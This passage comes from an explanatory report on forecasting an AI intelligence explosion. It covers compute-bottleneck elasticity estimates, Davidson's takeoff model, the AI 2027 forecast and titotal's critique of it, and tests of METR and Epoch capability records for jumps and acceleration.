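| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

To get the last column, Tadepalli drew values for the uncertain inputs 200,000 times. An explosion occurred in 49% of the draws. In another 37%, capability improved quickly enough but efficiency did not. He cautions against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges he chose to represent the published evidence. The finding that efficiency is the weaker of the two is more reliable, since it held in 80% of the draws.

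The rate of efficiency progress was by far the largest source of uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of that uncertainty, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%. No explosion occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% of draws in the fastest fifth.

The underlying estimates also differ widely. One, based on the falling price of running AI models, implies that efficiency more than triples each year. Another, which counts only the improvements in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments that did not depend on scale, implies that efficiency grows about 9% a year. Combined with Tadepalli's figure for research staff, these rates would give efficiency returns of about 1.4 and 0.1. His baseline pools four such estimates, so it is close to 1 partly because of how he weighted them.

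Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs AI researchers. He leaves out the compute needed for their experiments and for training their successors, and acknowledges that a shortage for either could prevent an explosion. His model also never reaches full automation. He treats AI with better judgement than any human researcher as merely more efficient, so the model may miss ways in which an explosion could be larger.

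### Compute for experiments

Even a million AI researchers would still have to find out which of their ideas work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats compute for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training new models as separate inputs, because a shortage of any of them can weaken the feedback loop. People disagree about how well thinking can replace experiments. Careful researchers can save compute by choosing better experiments or learning from small ones. But some methods that work in small models fail in large ones, so someone may eventually have to run a test that uses a lot of compute.

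Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce one limits the result. Suppose labour and compute start out equally important, and labour increases a hundredfold while compute stays fixed. With a σ of 2, total research effort rises about 30-fold. With a σ of 0.5, it nearly doubles, and no amount of extra labour could more than double it. In that case, automation could still give research a single boost, but the feedback loop would fade.

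In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu show that when σ is below 1, an explosion at fixed compute requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. They consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI. When σ is above 1, the condition is again that λ is larger than β.

The estimate of σ is based on data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 company-years in all. It uses changes in each company's mix of compute and staff as compute became cheaper relative to wages. If companies respond to cheaper compute by using much more of it per employee, compute and staff are good substitutes and σ is high. The estimate was 2.58, well into the range where an explosion is possible.

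The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the leading models. The relevant input is then the number of such experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute used to train a leading model. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments.

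The results disagree because each unit of compute became much cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. The leading models grew so quickly that the cost of an experiment near their size rose faster than wages. Over the same period, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. If raw compute is what matters, companies shifted spending toward it as it got cheaper, which suggests that it can substitute for researchers. If large experiments are what matter, the growing share went to experiments whose cost was rising faster than wages, which suggests that companies couldn't replace them with more researchers.

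The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also insecure, because it fell to 0.89, slightly on the side of complements, when they calculated compute prices differently.

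A better test would measure how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. Whitfill and Wu allow for researchers who can learn from experiments a thousandth of full size, but they treat this skill as fixed. If AI researchers kept improving at it, a fixed supply of compute would yield a growing number of useful experiments, and compute would become less of a bottleneck. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models. Nobody has shown how well this works for the discoveries that would matter most, such as a successor to the Transformer.

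### What smooth equations assume about continuity

A stays on a single curve until the date of divergence, so even an equation that diverges doesn't describe a discontinuity. In Eth and Davidson's scenario, where companies automate all AI research at once, the slope of the curve suddenly increases, but efficiency doesn't jump. Models that also cover partial automation make the slope change more gradually.

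The equations are smooth because modellers chose smooth functions. In Tadepalli's model, for example, each 1% improvement in technology shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by a fixed percentage. If the last few tasks all depended on one missing ability, that share would stay level for a long time and then collapse. A modeller could easily add such a collapse to the equation, which would then produce a jump at the point the modeller chose.

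The meaning of A also limits what the equations can describe. Ord points out that when A measures efficiency, the model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in its intelligence. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about whether small technical gains could suddenly add up to a new kind of ability, and a count of identical workers can't represent such a change.

More precise estimates of r would not fill this gap. Whether growth diverges depends on the returns at every level of ability that AI has yet to reach, and researchers can measure returns only at the levels it has already reached. An r of 1.2 today would be some evidence that automated research will accelerate, but the returns could still fall or leap later. Evidence about leaps has to come from the record of actual AI systems.

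## Simulations of the path from partial to full automation

A growth equation can show whether automated research accelerates, but it usually starts when AI already does all the research. A simulation also covers the years before that, when investment, chips, software and the share of work that AI can do all change together. More capable AI attracts more money, which pays for larger training runs and more research, which make AI more capable. By tracking these quantities over time, the simulation produces a date for each milestone and a length for the takeoff.

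Simulating the path to full automation requires many inputs. Tom Davidson's 2023 model has sixteen main ones and about fifty minor ones, by Astral Codex Ten's count. Like Tadepalli, modellers usually draw the uncertain inputs from ranges and run the model many times, so the results depend on both the ranges they chose and the model's structure.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson started from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, which estimated when developers could afford enough compute to train transformative AI. Cotra assumed that hardware and algorithms would improve at steady rates. Davidson instead used a growth law like Jones's, in which their progress depends on research effort, and let AI do part of the research before it could do all of it.

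Davidson's model measures every AI system by its effective compute, which is the compute used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Algorithms that are ten times as efficient count the same as ten times as much compute. Davidson's best guess was that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10³⁶ operations, roughly a trillion times what the largest systems had used when he published. He also guessed that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them.

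The simulation then repeats the same steps for each period:

1. Spending, hardware prices and software efficiency determine the effective compute of the largest training run.
2. The model converts this into a share of cognitive tasks that AI could do, by interpolating between the 20% and 100% thresholds.
3. AI takes over part of the research on chips and software, as far as there is compute to run it.
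4. The larger research effort improves chips and software, with deductions for duplicated work and for tasks that AI can't yet do.
5. Investment grows, slowly at first and much faster after a "wakeup" date when investors recognise what AI is worth.

The deduction for tasks that AI can't do uses the elasticity of substitution (σ). Davidson's setting corresponds to a σ of about 0.67, so human work and other scarce inputs hold back research even when AI labour is plentiful.

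Davidson thought there was a 50% chance that takeoff would last less than three years. Closing a 10,000-fold gap in three years requires effective compute to grow about 21-fold each year. He expected it to grow more than fivefold a year, which would close the gap in under six years, and thought growth could reach a hundredfold a year, which would close it in two. He guessed that AI would speed up research by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8 at the start of takeoff and by more later. In his simulations, this speedup made takeoff about 2.5 times shorter, so a three-year takeoff would last more than seven years without it.

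The evidence on the size of the gap is weak. Human brains have only about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and making a language model three times larger, with training data to match, takes about ten times the compute. These figures suggest a small gap. But AI is unusually good at some tasks, such as those that reward memory or have plenty of training data, so it might do 20% of cognitive work long before it can do the rest. People have also automated perhaps 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people farmed, using methods that were far from able to automate everything. Davidson therefore allowed for gaps from tenfold to a billionfold.

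His probabilities show how much the answer depends on the compute needed for AGI, and on which tasks one counts:

| Assumption | Takeoff under 1 year | Under 3 years | Under 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess, counting tasks across the economy | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| Counting only tasks in AI research | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| AGI needs about 10³¹ operations instead of 10³⁶ | 40% | 70% | 90% |

Takeoff looks slower when measured in AI research because AI should reach 20% of that work earlier, so the measured period begins sooner. Davidson found it hard to get a takeoff of more than ten years unless AGI needed at least 10³⁸ operations. He said all these probabilities were still in flux.

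When Astral Codex Ten tried different settings on the model's website, the predicted date of AGI changed easily, but the acceleration usually remained. It disappeared if extra researchers working in parallel added almost nothing, or if bottlenecks were extreme. Neither setting seemed to match experience in real economies, though no economy has had a hundred million AI researchers. The website's "conservative" preset also removed the acceleration, even with those two inputs at their normal values. Changing one input at a time, the usual way to test a model's sensitivity, can therefore make the result look more robust than it is.

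Astral Codex Ten also suspected that modellers keep adjusting inputs until the answer seems sensible. The model's date for AGI, 2043, was close to what people in the field already expected. This concern applies less to the three-year takeoff, since there was no conventional estimate to match.

### The takeoff forecast behind AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within three years. Its supporting research includes *Takeoff Forecast*, in which Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) forecast takeoff speed. They divided the path into four milestones and estimated how long people would need to get from each one to the next without AI's help or more training compute, then how much AI at each milestone would speed up the work.

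| Milestone | AI's speed-up of software research | Time for humans alone to reach the next milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 times | 15% chance of no time, otherwise about 4 years | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 times | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 times | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 times | n/a | April 2028 |

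The superhuman coder matches a company's best programmer but works 30 times as fast, and the company can run 30 times as many copies of it as it has human researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that it would speed up coding about a hundredfold but overall research only about fivefold, because people would still have to choose experiments, wait for them to finish and interpret the results.

At five times normal speed, four years of work takes nearly ten months, and at 25 times it takes about two months. The simulation raises the speed gradually from five to 25 times, and its median for the first step is about four months. The human-only times in the table add up to 118 years, but the forecast total is about one year.

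Nobody can measure how long people would need to invent a superintelligence unaided. The 80% interval for the last step runs from 2.4 to a million years, and the date of superintelligence could fall anywhere from June 2027 to after 2100. The speed-ups are also estimates, based partly on surveys of AI researchers about hypothetical situations. If every speed-up were half as large, the takeoff would take twice as long. In a note added in December 2025, the forecasters acknowledge that they relied substantially on intuition because there was too little evidence to extrapolate from.

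### The dispute over the AI 2027 model

The main technical criticism concerned the companion model, AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), which estimated when the superhuman coder would arrive. The model used data from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, to extrapolate AI's time horizon. This is the length of task that AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the model's code and assumptions.

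The forecasters gave about 40% probability to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, and all the doublings take a total of 4.5 / 0.1, or 45 months. The time horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, whether it starts at fifteen minutes or a nanosecond. titotal accepted that such a curve might be a reasonable approximation over a short period, but found little argument or data for choosing it.

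Two other tests were just as damaging. When run backwards, the model implied that AI research was going 66% faster than in 2022, while one of the forecasters put AI's contribution since then at only 3% to 30%. With just eleven data points, very different curves also fitted about equally well. The six that titotal drew, each with some argument behind it, gave arrival dates for the superhuman coder ranging from less than a year away to never.

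*Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts several of these points, and the AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for them. The poor result from running the model backwards came largely from a bug, and fixing it delayed the median date by nine months. Together, the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, plus a few smaller ones of the group's own, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 on Lifland's inputs and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

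They kept the accelerating curve and said they should have given it more weight. By their definition, an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, which steady exponential growth never reaches. This is a fair argument that the curve must bend upward eventually, but it doesn't show when that happens or that each doubling should take 10% less time than the last.

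The two sides also disagreed about whether such a model is worth using. titotal advised people to choose plans that work under extreme uncertainty and not to base life decisions on a model with so little support. The forecasters replied that the alternative to a flawed model is unaided intuition, and that a sensible plan for extreme uncertainty also has to allow for AGI arriving early.

The criticism mostly did not affect the forecast of a one-year takeoff, because *Takeoff Forecast* assumes that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. A later arrival would not by itself make the takeoff longer. But the takeoff forecast is based on even less data than the model titotal criticized, and Kokotajlo and Lifland soon replaced both.

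### The AI Futures Model and GATE

The replacement, described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), simulates the approach to full automation and the takeoff together. In the first stage, AI automates coding. This stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. In the second, AI improves at research taste, the ability to choose good directions, pick experiments and learn from their results. The third stage begins once AI matches the best human researcher, and follows its progress towards superintelligence. The compute available for experiments limits progress in all three stages.

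With typical inputs, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one predicted it in December 2031. Two of the five extra years came from a lower estimate of how much early AI systems would help, partly because the old model left out the growing difficulty of software research. New estimates of other inputs, slower growth in compute and staff, and the need for experiments each added about a year.

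The new model's takeoff is also slower. In the AI 2027 model, each doubling of research speed took about 70% as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last if better research taste is the only thing driving progress, and the doublings get shorter in only 38% of runs. Growing compute can still lead to superintelligence in the other runs, so the new model produces fewer extremely slow takeoffs as well as fewer extremely fast ones.

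With Lifland's inputs, the model gave a 43% chance of getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence in less than three years. He raised this to 60% for his own forecast, mainly because the model omits AI's help in designing and making chips and in the wider economy. Kokotajlo trusted the model less on takeoff speed than on timelines, and thought that how takeoff is modeled mattered more than getting better values for the inputs.

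Epoch AI's GATE model is closer to Davidson's. According to the AI Futures Project, GATE also starts from an estimate of the compute needed to train AGI, divides chip and software research into tasks, and lets AI speed up progress as it automates more of them. With GATE's median inputs, AGI arrives in 2034. The AI Futures Project also says that neither Davidson nor GATE's developers claim to model the period after AI research is fully automated well. GATE is therefore more useful for studying the approach to AGI than the later transition to superintelligence.

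Earlier versions of the AI Futures Project's model let better algorithms take effect immediately, although a company must first train a new AI with them. The August 2026 version simulates that training, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. This moves the model towards Ord's view that the length of each generation limits the feedback loop. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the earlier omission of training time as a reason to expect that the model still leaves out other delays. One forecaster allowed for such delays by setting a minimum takeoff of six months in a quarter of his simulated runs.

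### Predictions and events so far

Some of Davidson's inputs are already out of date. His model originally gave AGI around 2040, but compute and algorithms have improved faster than he expected, and with newer data it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project. Within months, Astral Codex Ten called his guess of about 2034 for the investors' wakeup date far too conservative. The central claim about a three-year takeoff is much harder to check, because nobody has measured what share of cognitive tasks AI could readily do.

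AI 2027 made more specific predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) found that quantitative progress had gone at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. By August 2026, the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70% to 90% of the scenario's, depending on the measures and how they are combined. Contrary to the scenario, China had not merged its AI projects by mid-2026, and one survey measure of public attention to AI had not risen as predicted.

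This is a good record for such a detailed scenario, but the forecasters scored their own predictions. They dropped some older predictions from the second comparison and lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping research when the scenario began. More importantly, all these results cover the period before takeoff. The scenario's superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, so even a perfect score by late 2026 would not confirm that superintelligence follows within about a year.

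The AI Futures Model's dates have moved earlier since its release in December 2025. At that time, Kokotajlo thought AI progress would more likely than not slow down within a year or two, but coding ability improved faster than he and Lifland expected. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Some of this shift came from new measurements, but Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him. At a doubling time of four months, that change alone moves the date about six months earlier.

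In August the group added a method that doesn't require choosing a time horizon. It uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and assumes that the part above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The part above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in spring 2028. If the current uplift were only 1.04, which he considered roughly the lowest plausible value, the same calculation would give spring 2030.

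The forecasters also extrapolated the revenue of the leading AI company. All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which the AI Futures Project found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be, because the same people chose the inputs for each method, the methods share most of the underlying model, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift calculation before he set his own uplift inputs. The group acknowledges that its members may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

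METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032, and in most runs research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. The forecast of very powerful AI in the 2030s therefore depends on compute and algorithms continuing to improve at about their current rates, which the simpler model assumes, but not on the larger model's complicated treatment of coding and research taste.

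Several of the most important inputs are still guesses:

- the compute needed for AGI, and the gap between partial and full automation
- the time horizon or uplift at which AI could replace a company's programmers
- how quickly research taste improves
- how badly a shortage of experiments would slow automated research
- how far AI can improve before it reaches a limit

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, from the think tank RAND, calls for outsiders to test influential models of this kind as thoroughly as economists and climate scientists test theirs. These outsiders would challenge the main assumptions, publish sensitivity analyses, and systematically compare predictions with outcomes. RAND wants universities, governments and civil society to share this work, independently of the companies whose future the models predict. titotal's critique shows the value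 of outside testing, since one person working in his spare time found an error that shifted the forecast by nine months.

Testers would also need forecasts with clear conditions. Until August 2026 the AI Futures Project had not made clear whether its dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down. It now forecasts what would happen if development went as fast as technically possible. A delay caused by regulation would not count against such a forecast, but testers would have to distinguish it from one caused by a mistake in the model.

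### How a simulation could include a jump

Like the growth equations, these simulations are smooth because of their assumptions. Effective compute grows gradually, and Davidson's interpolation converts it into a gradually rising share of automated tasks. Astral Codex Ten points out that a new kind of AI might work far better than deep learning at any level of compute, and that Davidson mostly set this possibility aside.

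The AI Futures Project, which uses the effective compute scale, has also grown more doubtful of it. By August 2026 it called the idea that a single quantity of training compute determines capability "increasingly fraught". If two systems with the same effective compute can differ greatly in capability, a smooth rise in effective compute doesn't guarantee a smooth rise in capability.

The simplest way to add a jump would be to have major discoveries arrive at random and multiply software efficiency. If they came at the past rate of about three in 14 years, the chance of at least one during a three-year takeoff would be 47%, and automated research might well raise it. A gain as large as the Transformer's 77-fold advance at 2017 compute levels would cover nearly half of Davidson's 10,000-fold gap on a logarithmic scale. It would save about 17 months at the average pace needed to close that gap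 in three years. But the Transformer's benefits arrived gradually, so the modeller would also have to decide how quickly developers could use a discovery.

A jump could come instead from the link between compute and tasks, if much of the remaining work depended on one missing skill. The AI Futures Model partly allows for this in coding, with an input that controls whether automation spreads over a wide range of ability or happens almost all at once. The AI 2027 forecast came closer to including a true jump. It gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher, in which case research would go straight to 25 times normal speed, skipping the stage at five times.

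Unused compute could have a similar effect. In both the AI Futures Model and Davidson's model, takeoff tends to be fast when AGI arrives early. Kokotajlo was unsure about this, because a vast amount of compute will have accumulated if AGI arrives late. The first methods to reach AGI will probably waste much of it, so a quick improvement could suddenly multiply the number of AIs that the same chips can run. To represent this overhang, a simulation would have to track how inefficient the first successful method is and how soon someone improves it.

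Each of these additions needs its own inputs, such as how often discoveries occur, how large they are, or how many tasks depend on the same skill. The simulation could then show how a jump would change the length of a takeoff, but those inputs would determine how likely the simulation is to produce one.

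## Testing capability records for jumps and acceleration

Unlike simulations, which contain only the jumps their makers put in, measurements of released AI systems can show whether jumps have happened. Two records are now long enough to check. METR tracks the length of software tasks that AI can complete, and Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one index. Neither record contains a jump close to the ten years of progress that AI Impacts required for a substantial discontinuity. In both, progress sped up around 2024 and has probably sped up again in 2026.

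### METR's time horizon

METR introduced its measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean so that one very slow attempt doesn't dominate. AI models then try the same tasks several times each. For each model, METR fits a curve for the chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t:

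p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the time horizon, the task length t at which p is one half, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6 should succeed on about 82% of one-hour tasks and about 30% of 48-hour tasks.

The time horizon measures how hard tasks are, based on how long they take people, not how long the AI works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI is typically several times faster than people on tasks it completes. The human times are also closer to those of a new hire or a freelancer than to those of someone who already knows the project. With a 50% success rate, results can still vary a lot from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed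 results on the rest.

In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026 on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. It estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase each year. Earlier estimates showed slower growth, including Greenblatt's (2025) figures for three periods in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* and two more that METR gave when it enlarged its task set in January 2026.

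| Period and tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Historical average, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| Since 2023, original task set | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023, enlarged task set | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| November 2026 update | about 110 days | 10 times |

Going from one hour to 27 hours takes 4.75 doublings. Over 20 months, that is one doubling every 4.2 months, somewhat slower than METR's latest rate. This check is crude because it uses only two points, which METR measured on different tasks. Tadepalli used the 131-day figure to estimate capability returns, so his estimate would be higher at the new pace.

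### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years, or even months. At first every model scores near zero, and later the best models all score near 100%, so one benchmark can't compare models from distant years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind Epoch's solution. It gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, and predicts scores from them:

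score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer searches for the capability and difficulty values that best fit all the known scores. Epoch can then compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks. The 2025 paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

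The data don't determine the size of a unit, because doubling every C and D and halving every α would leave the predicted scores the same. Epoch therefore fixes the scale with two models, putting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Ho and colleagues also found that capability on their scale predicts METR's time horizons fairly well. By their formula, five points on Epoch's index correspond to slightly more than one doubling of the time horizon.

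Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The best score among non-reasoning models had risen by 6 points a year. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, up from the previous high of 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

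### How large the jumps have been

AI Impacts' method for sizing a jump works well on this index. At 14 points a year, a gain of five points equals 0.36 years of progress, or a little over four months. The method then subtracts the time since the previous record. GPT-6 Astra was not yet in the data Epoch used in early September, where the latest release is from 13 August, so it probably came out less than three months before Claude Fable 5.2. That leaves a jump of between one and four months.

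The jump was larger when reasoning models first appeared. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 6.6 points above the previous best in September 2024, and o1 added another 6 points that December.

| Record | Gain | Earlier trend | Progress the gain was worth | Time since last record | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, September 2024 | 6.6 points | 6 a year | 13 months | 3 months | about 10 months |
| o1, December 2024 | 6.0 points | 6 a year | 12 months | 3 months | about 9 months |
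| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 5 points | 14 a year | 4 months | under 3 months | 1 to 4 months |

None of these comes near AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, which is too coarse for this index. At 14 points a year, meeting the threshold would take a gain of 140 points, and the best score has risen by only about 48 since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Still, o1-mini and o1 together moved the record about a year and a half ahead of its old trend within six months.

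Another way to judge a new record is to check whether it falls within the range the trend predicts. For the day Claude Fable 5.2 came out, Epoch's trend line gives a score of about 168, with a 90% range from about 164 to 174. The model scored at the top of that range, about five months ahead of the line. A single result like this might be luck or the start of a steeper trend.

### Telling a jump from a steeper slope

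A jump moves a trend line up and leaves its slope alone. A change of slope leaves the line where it is but makes every later year count for more. Both can happen at once, so a test should allow for both. If the record follows y = a + bt until time T, afterwards it follows

y = a + bt + J + c(t − T)

where J is the size of the jump and c is the increase in slope.

All these numbers come from Epoch's two trend lines. On 12 September 2024, when o1-mini came out, the line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the line for other models, so J was equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. The slope rose from about 6.4 to about 14.2 points a year. Two years later, the jump still accounted for 4.7 points of the difference between the lines, and the steeper slope had added about 16. Most of the gain from reasoning models therefore came from faster progress after they appeared. This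 fits the pattern Grace noticed in older technologies, where a jump was often the start of a faster trend.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more formally. It fitted eight kinds of curve, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a fixed date, to four measures. Epoch first fitted the curves to only the early data and used them to predict the scores of later models. It then added one data point at a time, refitting the curves and predicting again. It chose the curve with the smallest average error over the following six months, which guards against choosing one that matches the past closely but forecasts badly.

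Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the index, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, and a combination of mathematics benchmarks. Across these three, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. The line for reasoning models began with a one-off jump and was two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, based on a coding benchmark called WeirdML, followed a single straight line. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the work that companies have recently trained them for. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest change.

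For any one measure, several smoothly accelerating curves predicted about as well as the two straight lines. The data are therefore good evidence that progress sped up, but much weaker evidence that it jumped. Around the date of the supposed jump, the 90% ranges for a new model on Epoch's two lines overlap, at about 127 to 138 for non-reasoning models and 133 to 141 for reasoning models.

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated the change to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. It found that growth in the index sped up by 90% then, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% that October. A test that allows a change in slope but no jump can date the change too early, so the April date doesn't rule out reasoning models as the cause. Epoch's two lines cross in early February 2024, so a test that forced them to meet would put the change there even if nothing happened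 until September. With only a few large releases a year, the date of a change is much less certain than the fact that there was one.

Tests for acceleration also need a fixed baseline. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) discusses company safety rules that would apply if AI progressed much faster than its past trend, for example five times as fast for at least three months. If the trend included the latest data, gradual acceleration would keep raising it, and the rule might never apply. The result also depends heavily on which years set the baseline. Between Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 in November, the best score rose by about 11.5 points, a rate of about 27 points a year. That is about twice the trend for reasoning models but more than four times the trend before them.

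### Explanations for the acceleration

Reasoning models are the most common explanation for the change in 2024, but Epoch says the label covers several things that happened within a few months. Companies gave models more compute for answering, and they relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and gets rewards for success. This training is easiest when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Epoch's three accelerating measures draw mostly on those subjects, so progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

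Much heavier use of reinforcement learning could have caused a larger jump in 2025. Greenblatt had thought there were reasonably good arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, reached a little over two hours. He noted that progress had been somewhat faster than before but without very large jumps, even though companies had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning and carried out several training runs much larger than GPT-4's. This is some of the better evidence for continuity, because he had a plausible reason to expect a large jump and it did not happen.

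*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) models AI progress as two successive S-curves, one for base models and one for reasoning. It projected that reasoning would soon pass its point of fastest growth and that capability would then level off. The November measurements don't fit a plateau so far, but they can't rule out successive S-curves, since a new breakthrough could have started another one. METR avoids fitting S-curves because the early part of one looks exponential, so small differences in the data can greatly change the predicted ceiling.

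AI's own help with research has become a leading explanation for the acceleration in 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Researchers can't confirm that share from capability records, because a steeper line looks the same whether the cause is automated research, more compute or a better training method. Evidence about the cause has to come from inside the companies.

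### How the records can mislead

Benchmark scores can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose that capability, C in the index's formula, starts 4 units below the difficulty of a benchmark with a slope of 1 and rises by 2 units a year. The yearly scores are then 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. They leap in the middle and stall at the end, although capability rose at the same rate throughout. Once the best models are all near the top, a real jump in capability might barely change their scores. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI is now outpacing the tests built to measure it. Merging benchmarks helps, but Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest ones, on which few models have yet done well.

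METR's tasks ran into the same problem. By May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because too few tasks were that long. The problem was already visible in February, when Claude Opus 4.6 came out with a horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% range as 5.3 to 66 hours. In January the longest measured horizon had been about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months before Opus 4.6. At one doubling every 131 days, the central estimate puts Opus 4.6 about three months ahead of the trend. The range runs from two months behind to more than 13 months ahead, so a jump of a year could have happened without anyone being able to confirm it.

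The fitted curve can also produce odd results. METR (2026) recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, and the horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the performance was strictly better. The occasional failures on easy tasks had made the curve shallower, which raised the success rate it predicted on long tasks. Leaving out the tasks that METR had published, about 15% of the set, reduced the horizon to a little over seven hours. METR also corrected an error that had inflated recent horizons by up to 20%.

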